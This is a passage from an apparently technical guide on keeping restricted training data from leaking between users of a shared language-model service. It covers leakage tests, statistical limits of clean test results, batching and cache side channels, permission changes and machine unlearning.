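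That conclusion is too strong for non-interference. Access advantage compares two users of one system, whereas non-interference compares one user's answers across two datasets. Suppose Felix's assistant answers 90% of fraud questions correctly and a colleague without access gets 30%. The gap of 0.6 easily passes the access-advantage test. But if the colleague would have got only 10% from a model trained without the fraud rules, then training on them tripled the colleague's score, which is a serious leak.

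A small gap doesn't prove a leak either, because on similar domains, such as those in PubMedQA, the wrong adapter answers nearly as well as the right one. Access advantage is useful for checking that the software switches adapters when the user changes. To measure leakage, a tester needs to compare the system with one that never had the restricted data.

The result in the PubMedQA row also depends heavily on the attack. On the same adapters, one attack identified 10% of the documents and another identified 98%. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the DDI is only as good as the best available attack.

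#### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to extract a fraud rule and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, when every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts.

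A success rate of 1% would still mean 100 leaks a day in a service that receives 10,000 such requests daily. The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single attempt. If the company retrains the model with another random seed, the old result may not hold for the new model.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the attack that the tester used. Suppose a fault inserts a fraud rule into Priya's answer only when her question contains one particular ten-digit account number. Three hundred ordinary questions would almost certainly miss the fault, but anyone who knew the number could trigger it every time. Failed attacks therefore can't establish non-interference, however many the tester tries, although one confirmed leak refutes it. The general argument has to come from the inspection, and tests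 are useful for finding places where the code doesn't do what that argument assumes.

### The running service

People who share a server can affect one another's answers even if their models are completely separate. Suppose Priya's and Felix's requests are in the same batch. Longer fraud rules lead to a longer answer for Felix, so his request stays in the batch for more steps. This changes the shape of the computation and therefore the rounding, which changes a token in Priya's answer. The fraud rules have affected her answer even though they never reached her experts. The company can prevent this by using batch-invariant or fixed-shape computation, or by batching only requests that have the same access policy.

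Servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process the same opening text twice. If Priya and Felix begin with the same text, she must not receive results that the server computed with his experts. The server should look up cached results by access policy and model version as well as by text. Keeping a separate cache for each policy also prevents a quick reply from revealing that someone with different permissions recently asked the same thing.

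Loading adapters on demand creates another timing difference. If Priya gets an immediate response from an adapter she shares with Felix, she can tell that somebody used it recently. Keeping adapters in memory removes this signal. Fixed response times or separate hardware protect more broadly but cost more. A vendor should say so if its guarantee covers only the text of answers.

A user who names a closed domain should get the same error message, after the same delay, as she would for a domain that doesn't exist. Otherwise she could find out the names of secret projects. Detailed messages with file names belong in a log that only the operators can read.

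Every guarantee depends on the model receiving the right policy. A reviewer should confirm that the server looks up the policy using the user's verified identity, ignores any policy sent with the request, and stops if the lookup fails. The server should repeat the lookup for each request, because permissions can change while someone is logged in.

### When permissions change

Wutschitz and colleagues define non-interference using the current labels and assume that label changes take effect immediately. In practice, a search index may update overnight, and a model may not be retrained for weeks. A claim of non-interference should therefore include the longest possible delay between a change to an access list and its effect on answers.

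Removals are more urgent than additions. As Wutschitz and colleagues point out, a slow response leaks information when someone has lost access, but only makes answers less useful when someone has gained it. The work involved depends on the design. These are three possible changes in the example company, which has four domains and five models if it trains one per policy:

| Change | One model per policy | One expert per domain | Retrieval |
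|---|---|---|---|
| Olga loses access to the payments domain | Switch her to the model trained on common documents | Stop using the payments expert for her | Exclude the documents from her searches |
| The payments tests become closed to Olga but stay open to Priya | Withdraw Olga's model and retrain it without the tests | Retrain the payments expert on the code alone, and train a new expert on the tests | Change the label |
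| The company deletes the common documents | Retrain four models and drop the fifth | Delete one expert | Delete the documents and their index entries |

The first change is easy in every design, but only because a model for Olga's new policy already exists. If it didn't, she would have to use the public model until the company trained one.

Relabelling a file is the awkward case for expert models because it can require retraining. The company trained the payments expert on the code and the tests together, so Olga can't use it until it has been retrained. Priya can keep using the old version because she may read both documents. A company that expects to relabel many files should prefer small domains or use retrieval for those files.

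Stored items that depend on the old domain also have to change, including merged adapters, domain vectors, clusters and the table of perplexities. The inspection list is a good place to start looking for them.

If the company instead trains a single model with differential privacy, each new version trained on the same data uses up more of the privacy budget, the total leakage the company has decided to allow. Wutschitz and colleagues note that once the budget is used up, the company can't use the earlier data in an update, even if the labels have changed.

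#### Deletion and machine unlearning

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. Tiwari and colleagues distinguish it from their own goal, information-flow control. Unlearning handles occasional requests to remove any part of the training data, while information-flow control limits what influences each answer, using boundaries the company set before training.

Both goals matter when a company deletes a whole domain. If the system satisfies non-interference, deleting the fraud rules changes nothing for Priya, because she already gets the answers that a system without them would give. The deletion matters for Felix and for anyone who might obtain the weights. Removing the fraud expert completely removes the rules' influence if no other part of the system depended on them. If the shared layers were also trained on the fraud rules, some influence may remain,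 as Gururangan and colleagues found when they removed experts from DEMix.

To delete a single document, the company must retrain the expert for that document's domain on the remaining data. Some unlearning methods similarly train separate models on parts of the data and combine their outputs. Others adjust the weights to cancel the deleted data's influence without retraining from scratch. Without a proof that the result matches retraining, the company can only test for traces of the deleted data, and as with any leakage test, finding none doesn't prove that none remain. The company must also delete old checkpoints and backups that still contain the data's influence.

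#### Answers already given

No design can take back an answer that a user has already seen. When Olga loses access to the payments code, she still has the suggestions she saved and whatever she remembers, and the new policy protects only later answers.

Old answers can also get back into the system. If Olga reopens an earlier conversation, its text becomes part of her new query, and non-interference lets an answer depend on the query in any way. The service should therefore close conversations that drew on a domain the user can no longer access. Olga may also have pasted a suggestion that drew on payments data into the build scripts, which everyone can read, and the next training run would treat it as common data. If the company logs which domains contributed to each answer, it can find the conversations to close and the suggestions to look for in shared files.
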